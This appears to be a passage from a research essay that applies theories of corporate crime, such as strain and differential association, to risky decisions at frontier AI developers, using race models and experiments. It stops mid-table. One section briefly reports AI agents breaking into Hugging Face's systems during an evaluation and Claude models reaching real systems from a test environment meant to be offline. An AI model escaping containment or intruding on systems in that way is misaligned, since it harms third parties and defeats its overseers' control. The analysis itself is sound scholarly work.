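# Explaining Risky Conduct at Frontier AI Developers with Theories of Corporate Misconduct

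## What counts as misconduct, and four ways to explain it

Corporate misconduct occurs when a company, or someone acting for it, breaks a law, a binding duty or a commitment the company has made. Criminologists have studied its causes since the late 1930s, mainly in established industries such as manufacturing, mining, finance and chemicals. Some attribute it to the pressure that people in companies work under, others to what colleagues teach one another, to the justifications people find for doing what they would otherwise think wrong, or to the bad character of a few. Any of these explanations might apply to decisions at companies that build advanced AI systems, such as whether to release a model before testing is finished, how much to tell a regulator, and what to do with an employee's warning.

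Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. All five have published a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, for instance, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models that reach such a threshold need stronger security and tighter controls on use. The first company adopted such a policy in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve published frameworks, nine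 of which state conditions for halting a deployment.

Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with the written commitments in its framework, though the comparison is often difficult. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. Most companies kept their discretion over major steps with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would struggle to determine whether a company had kept its commitments. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute credits the five developers named above with fuller frameworks but finds that these still have "weak teeth". Because a company can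 hardly break an indefinite promise, vague wording reduces how much of its conduct counts as misconduct without making that conduct safer.

### Corporate crime and its neighbours

The American sociologist Edwin Sutherland founded the study of white-collar crime with a presidential address to a joint meeting of sociologists and economists in 1939. He later defined it as crime by a respectable person of high social status in the course of an occupation. To show that such crime was common, he followed 70 large corporations over an average of about 45 years and found 980 legal decisions against them (Simpson, 2019, *Reimagining Sutherland 80 years after white-collar crime*). Criminal courts had made only 158 of these. Sutherland counted the civil and administrative decisions too, because he thought business offences were the same kind of act as ordinary crimes and differed only in the procedure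 the authorities used. His best-known critic, Paul Tappan, replied in 1947 that nobody can call an act a crime until it meets the standards of criminal law, such as deliberate intent and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Following Tappan would leave researchers few cases to study. Simpson and several colleagues gathered 10,812 federal cases against large US companies for accounting fraud, bribery, anti-competitive behaviour and environmental violations, and fewer than 5 percent were criminal. Corporate criminologists have mostly sided with Sutherland. *The Criminology of Regulation* (Simpson and van Rooij, 2026) uses the criminologist John Braithwaite's definition of corporate crime as acts by companies or their officials that break criminal, regulatory or civil law and are "undertaken mainly to benefit the company". The criminologists Frank Pearce and Steve Tombs also include omissions. They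 require that the offence result from a deliberate decision or culpable negligence inside a legitimate business and fit that business's goals, procedures or culture.

These definitions leave out three kinds of conduct that a newcomer might expect to find in them:

- Crime against one's employer does not benefit the company. An engineer who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and sells them to a rival commits a crime at work, but not a corporate crime.
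- Honest error involves neither a deliberate breach nor negligence. The sociologist Diane Vaughan likewise keeps mistake apart from misconduct, as Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, note.
- Lawful but dangerous conduct breaks no law, however much harm it may do.

The last of these matters a great deal for AI because legislators have written few rules for it. Risky conduct is any decision that raises the chance of serious harm from AI, whether or not it breaks a rule. Misconduct and risky conduct only partly overlap, since a company can break a promise unrelated to safety or take a grave risk that no promise covers. Four decisions at an imaginary developer would be classified as follows.

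| Decision | Class |
|---|---|
| To keep a launch date, executives tell a regulator that a model passed a safety test which it failed. | Corporate crime, if the law forbids the false statement; also misconduct and risky conduct |
| The company launches a model without the outside test that its safety framework promises. No law requires the test. | Misconduct and risky conduct, but not corporate crime |
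| The company publishes a model's weights although its staff warn that criminals could remove the safeguards. No law or company policy covers the matter. | Lawful risky conduct, but not misconduct |
| Staff test a model with due care, a software fault hides a dangerous capability, and the company releases the model. | Honest error: the release raises the risk, but nobody broke a rule or neglected a duty |

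The launch without the outside test could change class under California law. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a company covered by the law might act illegally by breaking its own policy. The launch would then be a corporate crime in Braithwaite's broad sense. Stelling and colleagues point out that the law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Likewise, the honest error would look like negligence if two engineers had reported the software fault a month earlier and their manager had ignored them.

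### Using theories of lawbreaking to explain lawful risks

The main argument for applying criminology here is that most of the causes it proposes do not depend on whether the conduct is illegal. A manager under a deadline feels the same pressure either way. Simpson and van Rooij make the general point by comparing criminologists, who start with illegal and deviant behaviour, with scholars of regulation, who start with risky behaviour in markets. Both look for root causes and study how organisations come to accept deviance as normal. AI law is also new and varies from place to place, so two companies could make the same decision for the same reasons, with only one of them breaking the law.

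Some of the theories carry over better than others. Explanations based on pressure, or on gradual acceptance of warning signs, require only a goal and a danger. Explanations based on learning or rationalization also require a rule, because they concern how people come to approve of breaking it or excuse themselves for doing so. Suppose the staff who published the model's weights sincerely believed that openness was right, and no law or promise forbade publication. They would have had nothing to excuse, so rationalization could not explain what they did. A safety framework helps by providing a rule that the company itself has accepted.

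One objection is that this scope stretches the theories too far. Fraud, broken promises and bold product launches may have no common cause, and findings about a category that includes all three could depend on how a researcher defined it. Simpson gives an example from sentencing research, where courts appear lenient towards white-collar offenders under one definition of the term but not under another. Some criminologists accept the wider scope and no longer use lawbreaking as the criterion. Hart, Bavin and Lynes (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Capitalism, and the Logic of Harm*, start from social harm and sort the harms of AI into four types after a thematic analysis of 224 sources. Their approach can cover harms that legislators have not yet addressed, but it relies heavily on the researcher's judgment of what is harmful. A more modest answer is to distinguish between corporate crime,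 misconduct and risky conduct, so that readers can see which of them a finding concerns.

Critics can also object that looking for the causes of misconduct in a launch assumes that the launch was wrong. A developer may reply that it made a reasonable judgment under uncertainty, and that informed people disagree about the size of the risk. This objection is serious for anyone who treats every defence of a decision as a rationalization, because no reply could then count in the company's favour. It is less serious for a researcher who first establishes what the company decided and which rule, if any, it broke, and then asks the same questions about cautious decisions as about risky ones.

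### The explanations and the levels at which they work

*When Business Breaks the Rules* (Lord and Levi, 2025) argues that researchers should look for the mechanisms and conditions that lead to corporate offending in some cases but not others, so that regulators can fit their remedies to the causes. On this approach, each explanation is a claim about what would have happened if one factor had been different. The launch without the promised outside test can serve as the example.

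The incentive-pressure explanation is that pressure from goals, rewards and rivals led the managers to launch without waiting for the test. Criminologists call one form of this pressure strain. In this explanation, the same managers would have waited if they had had a later deadline or a bonus that did not depend on the launch.

Differential association is Sutherland's own theory that people learn to break rules from close associates who approve of breaking them. Under this theory, the test would go ahead if the same manager, with the same deadline and bonus, worked on a team that takes the framework seriously.

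A rationalization is a justification that lets people do what they would otherwise think wrong, such as "a rival will release something worse next month". If nobody at the company had found such a justification convincing, the managers would have felt the same pressure but held back.

Individual malice explains misconduct by the bad intent or bad character of particular people. If this explanation is right, the company would run the test if those people were replaced and nothing else changed. The term covers people who want to cause harm, as well as those who are dishonest, reckless or indifferent, who are much more common.

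Vaughan offers another competing explanation, the "normalization of deviance", in which a group comes to treat repeated warning signs as normal. On this account, the launch would be the latest in a series of small exceptions that had each seemed harmless. The company would have stopped if someone who had no part in the earlier exceptions had judged this one.

These accounts explain misconduct at different levels. Malice applies to individuals and differential association to groups. Normalization develops in groups and can spread through a whole firm. Incentive pressure can act on an individual through a bonus, a firm through its need for money, or a whole industry through competition. Rationalization is usually treated as individual, but *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (2025), which extends a standard model of fraud to AI, applies it to institutions, where staff share the beliefs that justify a deception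 before it happens.

The level matters because a factor all companies share cannot by itself explain why they behave differently. Competition might explain haste across the AI industry, but not why one developer skipped a test that another ran. Evidence from other industries suggests such differences between firms can be large. Simpson cites a study of 547 Dutch chemical companies in which 6.9 percent accounted for 24.5 percent of the safety violations. She adds that patterns like this may partly reflect where inspectors look.

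### What researchers have written about AI companies

Lord and Levi say that criminology "has largely marginalized" business offending, in part because public datasets are scarce. There is even less literature on frontier AI developers, and much of it relies on analogy.

An early example is *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron* by Amy Winecoff (2024), a fellow at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy organisation. Winecoff attributes the energy company's collapse in 2001 to a culture that prized competition and risk-seeking over risk management, rather than to a few bad apples. She sees four dangers for AI companies in that culture. Enron professed values such as "integrity" but did not practise them. Employees who questioned its accounts met indifference or retaliation. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from Enron in 2000 and was too close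 to its client to be critical. Executives also hired and promoted people who shared their ideology, which left few who could see the firm's weaknesses. An important difference, Winecoff notes, is that AI companies might face no legal consequences for the harm they do, though she wrote before California passed its law.

Winecoff's comparison with Enron is a useful list of things to look for, but it is weak evidence about causes. Enron is a single case, chosen because it failed, and she does not compare it with an equally aggressive company that stayed within the law. Her account also combines several explanations. Her warning that companies promote people only for work on core products is about incentive pressure, while her worry about hiring from a single social circle is more about what colleagues learn from one another.

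Legal scholars and criminologists have also written about Big Tech, a group that overlaps with the frontier developers. Crofts (2024), in *Reconceptualising the crimes of Big Tech*, argues that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft cause familiar corporate harms, and that their reputation for being exceptional helps them escape criminal law. In a registry of US corporate prosecutions, she found only one of the five, Google, which agreed to forfeit $500 million in a 2011 case about improper advertising. She partly blames criminal law's bias towards individuals, since courts struggle to say what a corporation knew or intended. Jiménez (2025), in *The crimes of digital capitalism*, follows the digital industry's supply chain from lithium mining to AI surveillance. Both works focus on harms already under way rather than on decisions that raise the risk of a future catastrophe.

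A few recent papers come closer. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies Vaughan's theory to AI developers. It opposes the "amoral calculator" model, which blames failures on bad actors making bad calculations, and calls that model the more comfortable explanation. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how people in the field deflect accountability by presenting AI as inevitable or too complex to govern, and how commercial pressure makes accountability a lower priority. Lemieux and Abouzeid are more cautious. They examined AI incidents from 2026 and concluded that normalization of deviance at the organisations involved "remains a hypothesis", because one episode per organisation cannot show that an organisation repeatedly accepted deviance.

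Most of their paper, however, belongs to a different line of research, which treats the AI systems themselves as the offenders. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, proposes this as a field of study and distinguishes deviant, unlawful and criminal behaviour by AI agents, meaning systems that act with some autonomy. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) uses differential association to ask whether an AI agent that cheats will adopt the excuse "everyone does it" from another agent. An answer would reveal very little about the people who run AI companies.

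The same event can raise questions about both machines and companies. In July 2026, agents built on an OpenAI research model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. We can ask why the agents did this, and also why OpenAI staff did not respond adequately to signs of trouble that an internal team had noticed in late May. OpenAI has acknowledged that weaknesses in its response to early warnings contributed to the incident. Anthropic's case also raises both kinds of question. Its Claude models reached real systems from a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and the company's first review of the transcripts missed one of the four incidents.

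## Incentive pressure: goals, rivals and money

In 1938 the American sociologist Robert Merton traced crime to a gap between goals and means. He argued that Americans of every class learn to want money, but many have no honest way to get much of it, and some of them break the law out of frustration. Merton was mainly explaining crime among the poor. Critics have cited white-collar crime as evidence against him, since executives have plenty of honest ways to earn a living. But he also thought that goals rise with income. He later wrote that Americans want about 25 percent more than they earn, however much that is, and want a little more once they have it.

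### From a blocked goal to an offence

Robert Agnew, Nicole Leeper Piquero and Francis Cullen developed this idea into an explanation of white-collar crime in a chapter of Simpson and Weisburd's *The Criminology of White-Collar Crime* (2009). They start from Agnew's general strain theory, in which a strain is any event or condition that people dislike. Someone may fail to reach a goal, lose something valuable, or face something unpleasant such as demands from creditors. The mere prospect of these things can be a strain too. The earlier example of a developer that launches a model without the outside test it promised would run as follows:

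1. The managers have a goal that matters to them, such as releasing the model before the company next asks investors for money.
2. They realise that they will miss the goal if they keep the promise, because the test needs another month.
3. The prospect of failure makes them angry, frustrated or afraid, and they feel that they must do something.
4. They choose a response. They could ask the investors for more time, put up with the delay, or skip the test.

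The goal in the second step is what people expect to achieve or the least they can accept. Falling short of an ideal causes little strain because people don't fully expect to reach it. A developer that hopes to cure all disease will probably feel less pressure from that hope than from a revenue forecast it gave its bank. Strain is also greater when the goal is central to people's lives, or when the shortfall is large, lasts a long time or seems unfair to them.

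Most people under strain choose a lawful response at the fourth step or endure the strain. Agnew and colleagues therefore list conditions that make an offence more likely, such as a lack of help from others, little to lose, and a low chance of punishment. The list also includes beliefs that excuse the offence and associates who approve of it, which are the main causes in two of the rival explanations. Including them makes strain theory more realistic but harder to test against its rivals, because evidence that colleagues or excuses matter would also fit strain theory.

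Agnew and colleagues explain corporate crime through the people who run a company, since the company itself has no feelings. Managers face pressure from shareholders, creditors and the stock market to make a profit, and their own pay often depends on it. Pressure also passes down the hierarchy. An executive who opposed making an unsafe car was told, "Shut up or go looking for another job." Other managers identify so closely with the company that its troubles upset them even when their own position is safe. That could matter at AI developers, where many employees believe in the company's mission.

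The evidence for this chain of steps was incomplete when Agnew and colleagues wrote. Studies tended to find more corporate crime where profits were low or falling, or where a whole industry was depressed, but the results were mixed. Low profits are also only a rough sign of a blocked goal, since a company may be satisfied with modest profits or may make large ones and still fall short of what it promised shareholders. No study had measured the gap between economic goals and results in both offenders and non-offenders.

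In a randomized experiment reported in *Do Frustrated Economic Expectations and Objective Economic Inequity Promote Crime?* (Rebellon, Piquero and colleagues, 2009), angrier participants reported a higher likelihood of stealing from an employer, which supports the link general strain theory draws between anger and crime. Having people to turn to made no significant difference, although general strain theorists expect it to. The experiment concerned theft from a company rather than crime on its behalf, and people who say they might steal may never do so.

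### Pressure, greed and opportunity

Greed is a wish for more when nothing blocks a person's expectations or threatens what they have. It overlaps with the pressure of blocked expectations or threatened losses, since a greedy person can set a goal so high that ordinary success feels like failure. But the two motives lead to different predictions. If managers skipped a test because a loan would fall due before the test ended, a later due date would have removed their reason for skipping it. Greedy managers would still have looked for another way to profit.

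Offenders' own accounts support the pressure explanation, though not decisively. Convicted white-collar offenders more often say they wanted to prevent a loss than to get rich. Researchers call this fear of loss the "fear of falling". But Agnew and colleagues point out that it is also the more respectable motive to admit to.

Opportunity is a situation in which the act is possible, and it is the only condition on Agnew and colleagues' list that an offence strictly requires. AI developers have plenty of it, because they run most of their own safety tests and word many of their commitments vaguely. But opportunity does not explain why anyone takes it. For example, three managers might all be able to shorten a test without anyone noticing. The first is under pressure and shortens it because the company will run out of money in the spring. The second is not under pressure but shortens it because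 an early launch would double an already large bonus. The third has neither reason and lets the test run.

### A race between two developers

Competition can put pressure on two companies even when neither is greedy or short of money. Suppose developers A and B are each about to release a model, and each can either complete its safety tests or shorten them by a month. The following numbers are illustrative.

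Developers A and B would each earn 10 if both completed their tests. If only one cuts its tests short, it releases its model a month before the other and takes 4 from its rival. Each cut also raises the chance of a serious accident. An accident at one company would bring public anger and stricter rules for both, so each cut costs each developer 3. If A cuts alone, it gets 10 + 4 − 3 = 11, while B gets 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. If both cut, neither gains a lead and each gets 10 − 3 − 3 = 4.

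| | B completes its tests | B cuts a month |
|---|---|---|
| A completes its tests | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| A cuts a month | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B completes its tests, A does better by cutting (11 rather than 10). If B cuts, A still does better by cutting (4 rather than 3). B faces the same choice, so both cut and each gets 4, although each would have got 10 if both had completed their tests. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

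A developer gains by cutting tests whenever the lead is worth more than its own loss from the added risk. Here the difference is 4 − 3 = 1, so a fairly small change can remove the temptation. If a regulator fines developers 4 for cutting and catches half of those who do it, the expected penalty is 2. A then gets 9 from cutting when its rival completes its tests, compared with 10 from completing its own. When the rival cuts, A gets 2 from cutting and 3 from completing, so A completes its tests either way. A would also complete them without any fine if a month's lead were worth only 2, for example because customers sign long contracts and rarely switch.

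If both companies were richer and started from 20, cutting would still bring each of them 1 more. The same would be true whether an accident cost the public 50 or 500, as long as the developers did not have to pay for it. Unlike strain theory, the table therefore predicts that a wealthy developer with no blocked goals will be just as tempted to cut as a struggling one.

Real developers release one model after another, which gives them a reason not to cut tests short. Suppose each of two companies completes its tests as long as the other does, and cuts them short in every round after the first breach. A company that breaks the arrangement gains 1 now and loses 6 in every later round. Completing the tests is then the better choice if a developer values each round more than a seventh as much as the one before it. The arrangement fails, however, if neither company can see how long the other tested.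 It also fails if they believe that the first to build a much more powerful system will win permanently, since there would be no later rounds.

Some safety frameworks contain clauses that resemble this arrangement. OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Versions of Anthropic's policy before its February 2026 revision also allowed weaker safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. The argument for such clauses is that a careful company does little to make anyone safer if it holds back while a careless one takes the market.

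In the two-developer race, a promise to match any cut immediately would help. A would know that cutting leads to 4 rather than 11, and would prefer to stay at 10. But the clauses only allow the company to relax its requirements, and a rival that cares little about accidents has no reason to fear this. With five or more developers, the least careful one could release all the others from their promises.

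### Experiments and evidence from other industries

J. Scott Armstrong, a researcher at the Wharton School, tested whether people acting as company directors would knowingly harm the public. His paper *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (Armstrong, 1977) describes a role-play about Panalba, a real antibiotic sold by the US drug company Upjohn. Each group of seven played the board and had 45 minutes to decide what to do. Participants read an estimate that the drug caused 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year. Competing drugs worked just as well at about the same price, and the Food and Drug Administration planned a ban. The board could recall the drug at once, keep selling it and fight the ban by legal and political means, or choose one of three options in between.

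None of the 57 control groups recalled the drug, and 79 percent tried to stop the ban, although nobody had told them to maximise profit. When Armstrong described the same decision to 71 people outside the role-play, 97 percent called it irresponsible and 2 percent said they would have made it. He found no significant differences between groups by age or nationality, and concluded that the role of director affected the decisions more than who filled it.

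Armstrong then told some boards that they had a duty to everyone with a stake in the company, and put representatives of customers, employees, suppliers and the local community on others. Both kinds of board also received estimates of what each group would lose. Compared with a recall, stopping the ban would save shareholders $16 million and cost customers $33.8 million. Only 22 percent of these 116 boards tried to stop it. The wider duty and the loss estimates worked only in combination, and boards that received the estimates without the wider duty behaved no better than the others.

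The participants were students and managers on training courses, with no real money or patients at stake. The materials also favoured the drug, since three of the seven directors began on its side and the president's notes named a friendly judge who might block the ban. But most groups made the same choice as the real company. Armstrong, relying on the writer Morton Mintz, reports that Upjohn obtained an injunction and used political pressure to keep Panalba on sale. Armstrong also says the company refused to answer his own requests for information. The role-play is good evidence that people can accept grave harm as part of a job, but weaker evidence about strain, because the directors had no target to meet and no competitor about to overtake them.

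In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds of a game in which they made words from seven letters. One group was told to do its best. Another had a goal of nine words per round, which only about one person in ten had reached in a pilot study. A third had the same goal and could earn $2 each time it was met. The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and reported whether they had made nine words. They believed their reports were anonymous, but the researchers had hidden a set of letters in the papers that let them match each report to the work.

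| Condition | Students | Falsely claimed nine words at least once | Did so when they had made exactly eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 rounds |
| Goal, no reward | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 rounds |
| Goal and $2 a round | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 rounds |

Students given a goal cheated more even without a reward, although the difference was only barely statistically significant. Adding a monetary reward did not significantly increase cheating further. Students were most likely to lie when they had just missed the target. A developer might therefore be most tempted to lie when a model has almost passed a safety test, or when testing will end only a few days after a planned launch.

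Even with a goal and a reward, about seven students in ten never cheated. Schweitzer and colleagues also warn that goals may have little effect on honesty where others can check the results. They do cite one case from business, that of the retailer Sears, which had set difficult goals for the service advisers in its car-repair shops. In the early 1990s, California regulators found that the shops performed unnecessary repairs 90 percent of the time. The company's chairman said the goal-setting process had "created an environment where mistakes did occur".

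Success can also precede lawbreaking at large companies. Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010), in *Why "good" firms do bad things*, studied manufacturers in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The sample covered 194 firms between 1990 and 1999, according to *Doing Well by Doing Bad*, a summary in the magazine strategy+business. Firms were more likely to act illegally when they performed above their own aspirations or above outsiders' expectations. The effect was stronger for prominent firms, defined as those on *Fortune* magazine's list of most admired companies.

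A simple version of strain theory predicts the opposite, since these firms had met their goals. Mishina and colleagues offer two explanations. One is loss aversion. Managers who have done unusually well fear falling back, and may break the law to keep up results they cannot sustain honestly. This fear is close to the anticipated strain that Agnew and colleagues describe. The other is hubris, meaning that success convinces managers they can get away with anything. Hubris belongs with explanations based on character rather than pressure. A link between good results and later offences cannot show whether loss aversion or hubris was the cause.

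The raw count of offences also needs careful interpretation. The *Pacific Standard* article *Moral Dilemma of ‘What Have You Done For Me Lately?’* reports that prominent firms committed 382 of the 469 illegal acts in the sample. This is a count, not a rate, so it partly depends on how many prominent firms there were and how large they were. Many of the cases also came from newspaper searches, and journalists pay more attention to famous companies.

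### Signs of pressure at AI developers

The leading AI developers resemble Mishina's prominent firms more than the struggling companies in older studies. They are famous and have grown very quickly, and investors expect that growth to continue. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing initial public offerings (first sales of shares to the public) that might set records. Axios, in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), said the two companies were trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Anthropic has since completed its sale. A public company has to report its results regularly, which gives managers more chances to disappoint investors.

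The companies acknowledge competitive pressure. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* quotes an Anthropic paper's warning that, without global coordination, companies and governments will make difficult safety decisions "while under competitive and geopolitical pressures". The race table shows roughly this situation. Still, acknowledging pressure does not show that the pressure changed any particular decision, and a company may have its own reasons for blaming its circumstances.

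Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, argued in early 2025 that incentives had overwhelmed moral restraint at AI companies. The incentives it described included money, researchers' fear that a competitor would publish first, and the satisfaction of solving what the physicist Robert Oppenheimer called a "technically sweet" problem. It also repeated an anecdote about an AI start-up employee who put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50 percent. Asked how he could keep building it, he said that in the meantime he had "a nice house and car". Such anecdotes make the explanation plausible, but they cannot show how common these motives are.

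Reported cuts to testing time are closer to the kind of decision that needs explaining. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the work, reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to assess new models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it balanced speed with thoroughness. A few days later it published the revised framework with the clause about rivals. This timing fits the pressure explanation but does not show that competition caused either change. Shorter tests are also not necessarily worse, and to judge whether these were, researchers would need to know what longer tests would have found.

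In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026), Axios described a split between rank-and-file researchers and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI. Staff accused management of putting winning the technology race above safety. Some interviewees thought humans could keep control of much more capable systems, while others wanted to pause training new models.

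Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied that a company must always choose between moving fast and being safe. He promised that Anthropic would resist business and political pressure, and would train and deploy models faster only once it had enough confidence that they were safe. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defend their investment by pointing to medical and scientific benefits and to the danger of China overtaking the United States.

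The pressure explanation predicts such a split, because executives answer to investors and most researchers do not. Other explanations also fit. Researchers may see dangers in unreleased models that executives underestimate, or executives may know about safeguards that a single research team does not see. People who talk to journalists are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues. However, the concern extends well beyond the Axios interviews. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The petition asked the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development if the technology began to advance beyond human control.

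Pressure from a shared market should also move companies in the same direction, and it may have done so on military use. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Its reviewers flagged the shift as a source of current harm. Revenue from defence contracts and fear of losing them to rivals could explain why four companies with different cultures made the same change, but so could a shift in the political climate or a sincere belief that democracies need the technology.

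### Pauses, a delayed share sale and calls for a slowdown

Events in 2026 suggest that Ethics Unwrapped was too pessimistic in thinking it unlikely that anyone would slow the race on moral grounds. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. It was also slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). From September 20 to October 1 the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its own *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

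Between the two pauses, the heads of both companies, Amodei and Altman, called for the whole field to slow down. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported on September 12 both their calls for caution and OpenAI's plan to delay its share sale. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. President Donald Trump called the idea of a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China.

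These events count against the claim that competition leaves companies no choice. OpenAI stopped work that its rivals could continue, and put off a sale that would have raised money. But both pauses were short, and each followed a safety failure. OpenAI announced the August pause about a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the September pause came after a new lapse in containment. A company in the race table that had just had an accident would raise its estimate of the loss from another. If that loss rose from 3 to 5, more than the lead is worth, cutting would no longer be worthwhile. A pause under those conditions is compatible with self-interest, so it does not show that the pressure had gone. On September 1, two weeks after announcing the first pause, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly. It said the model had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity,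 and that only trusted testers would have its most powerful capabilities in that area at first.

The calls for a slowdown fit the table even better, because two developers who would both prefer the 10 they get from mutual restraint have good reason to ask for a rule that binds them both. Axios similarly described executives and researchers as seeing a race that they could not safely slow on their own (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A sceptic could reply that such calls cost nothing, or that leading companies would benefit from rules that hold back smaller competitors. Delaying a share sale costs more than making a statement, though companies also delay sales for commercial reasons.

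### Why rivals under similar pressure act differently

The main objection to the pressure explanation is that competition faced by all developers cannot explain why they act differently. In August 2026, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two companies were competing for the same customers, and both were preparing to go public.

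The pressure on these companies may have been less equal than it looks. Strain depends on the gap between a company's results and its managers' expectations, so two companies with the same revenue can be under very different strain. A month's lead is also worth more to a developer that is slightly behind than to one that is far ahead. This argument has some merit, but it can be used to explain away almost any counterexample to the theory. If researchers infer pressure from a company's haste and a lack of pressure from its caution, they haven't explained either. They need to measure pressure beforehand, for instance from internal targets, financing deadlines and rivals' launch dates.

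Another possibility is that the models differed. OpenAI could not exclude a critical level of danger in Astra, while Anthropic judged that its safeguards were sufficient. If both companies were right, they faced different risks and may have applied equally strict standards, so their different conduct would not necessarily reflect different motives.

The August episode is also hard to explain by stable differences between the companies, such as a fixed culture or the founders' character. Axios noted that Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two, so the roles had reversed. Incentives could explain the reversal more easily because they can change in a few weeks. The Future of Life Institute's rankings also changed quickly, with Meta rising from sixth place to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh. But a company's scores can change because it published a new policy,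 whether or not its decisions became safer.

Comparing developers with different sources of money gives a rougher test. Google DeepMind and Meta can pay for AI research from advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on outside investors. If a shortage of money were the main cause of risky conduct, Google DeepMind and Meta should be clearly safer. The Future of Life Institute's results do not show that pattern, since OpenAI led the risk assessment category while Meta came fourth overall. This weakens the version of the theory based on financial need. It weakens the version based on the race much less, because in that version a rich company gains as much from a month's lead as a poor one.

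Studying the same company over time would be more informative than comparing rivals, because many features of the company stay constant. If competition shortens safety tests, a developer's tests should be shorter when a rival is about to launch than when the developer has a comfortable lead. Researchers would have to allow for improvements in the tests and for differences between models. They would also need records of when each test began and ended, and who decided to stop it. They could use the same records to look for the near-miss effect that Schweitzer and colleagues found, by checking whether developers make more exceptions when a test could delay a launch by days than when it could delay it by months.

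## Learning from colleagues: differential association

Differential association might explain why one team runs a safety test that another skips, because it starts from the particular people each employee works with. Competition cannot explain this difference, since both teams face it. Sutherland meant the theory to cover every kind of crime, from juvenile delinquency to price-fixing, and he thought people learned to offend in much the same way as they learn anything else.

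### How a recruit learns to skip a safety step

Sutherland's central claim is that people learn to break rules by communicating with others, mostly in close personal groups. They learn techniques, simple or complicated, along with the motives, attitudes and excuses that go with them. Sykes and Matza's *Techniques of Neutralization*, which later listed the standard excuses, calls his theory the classic statement of the view that delinquency is learned.

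Sutherland used the word "definition" for an attitude towards a rule that one person passes to another. "Always do the check" is a definition unfavourable to violation, and "nobody reads the checks" is a favourable one. People break the rule when the favourable definitions they have absorbed outweigh the unfavourable ones. The weight of each depends on four features of the relationship it comes from:

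- Frequency is how often the two people are in contact.
- Duration is how long the contact lasts.
- Priority is how early it comes. Sutherland had childhood in mind, but at work it could mean the first months in a job.
- Intensity is how much the learner respects the other person or feels close to them.

Sutherland added that general needs and values cannot explain crime, since honest behaviour expresses the same needs and values. A wish for money leads some people to commit fraud and others to work overtime. His view conflicts with that of strain theorists, who treat a blocked goal as a cause of crime in its own right.

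Suppose a developer's safety framework says that a second engineer must rerun any test whose result falls near a danger threshold. A new engineer could learn to skip the rerun as follows:

1. In her first week, company trainers tell her that reruns are compulsory.
2. Before her first launch, her team lead says that only surprising results need one. The lead shows her how to mark a test "confirmed" by attaching the log of the original run.
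3. She sees one colleague win praise for finishing early without a rerun, while another who insisted on one gets a reputation for being slow.
4. At the next launch she skips the rerun without asking anyone. A few months later she shows a newcomer how to attach the old log.

The following illustrative numbers show how the weighting works. They are a tally of what the engineer hears in her first three months, with more weight given to people she respects or knows well.

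| Who speaks to her | Remarks | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
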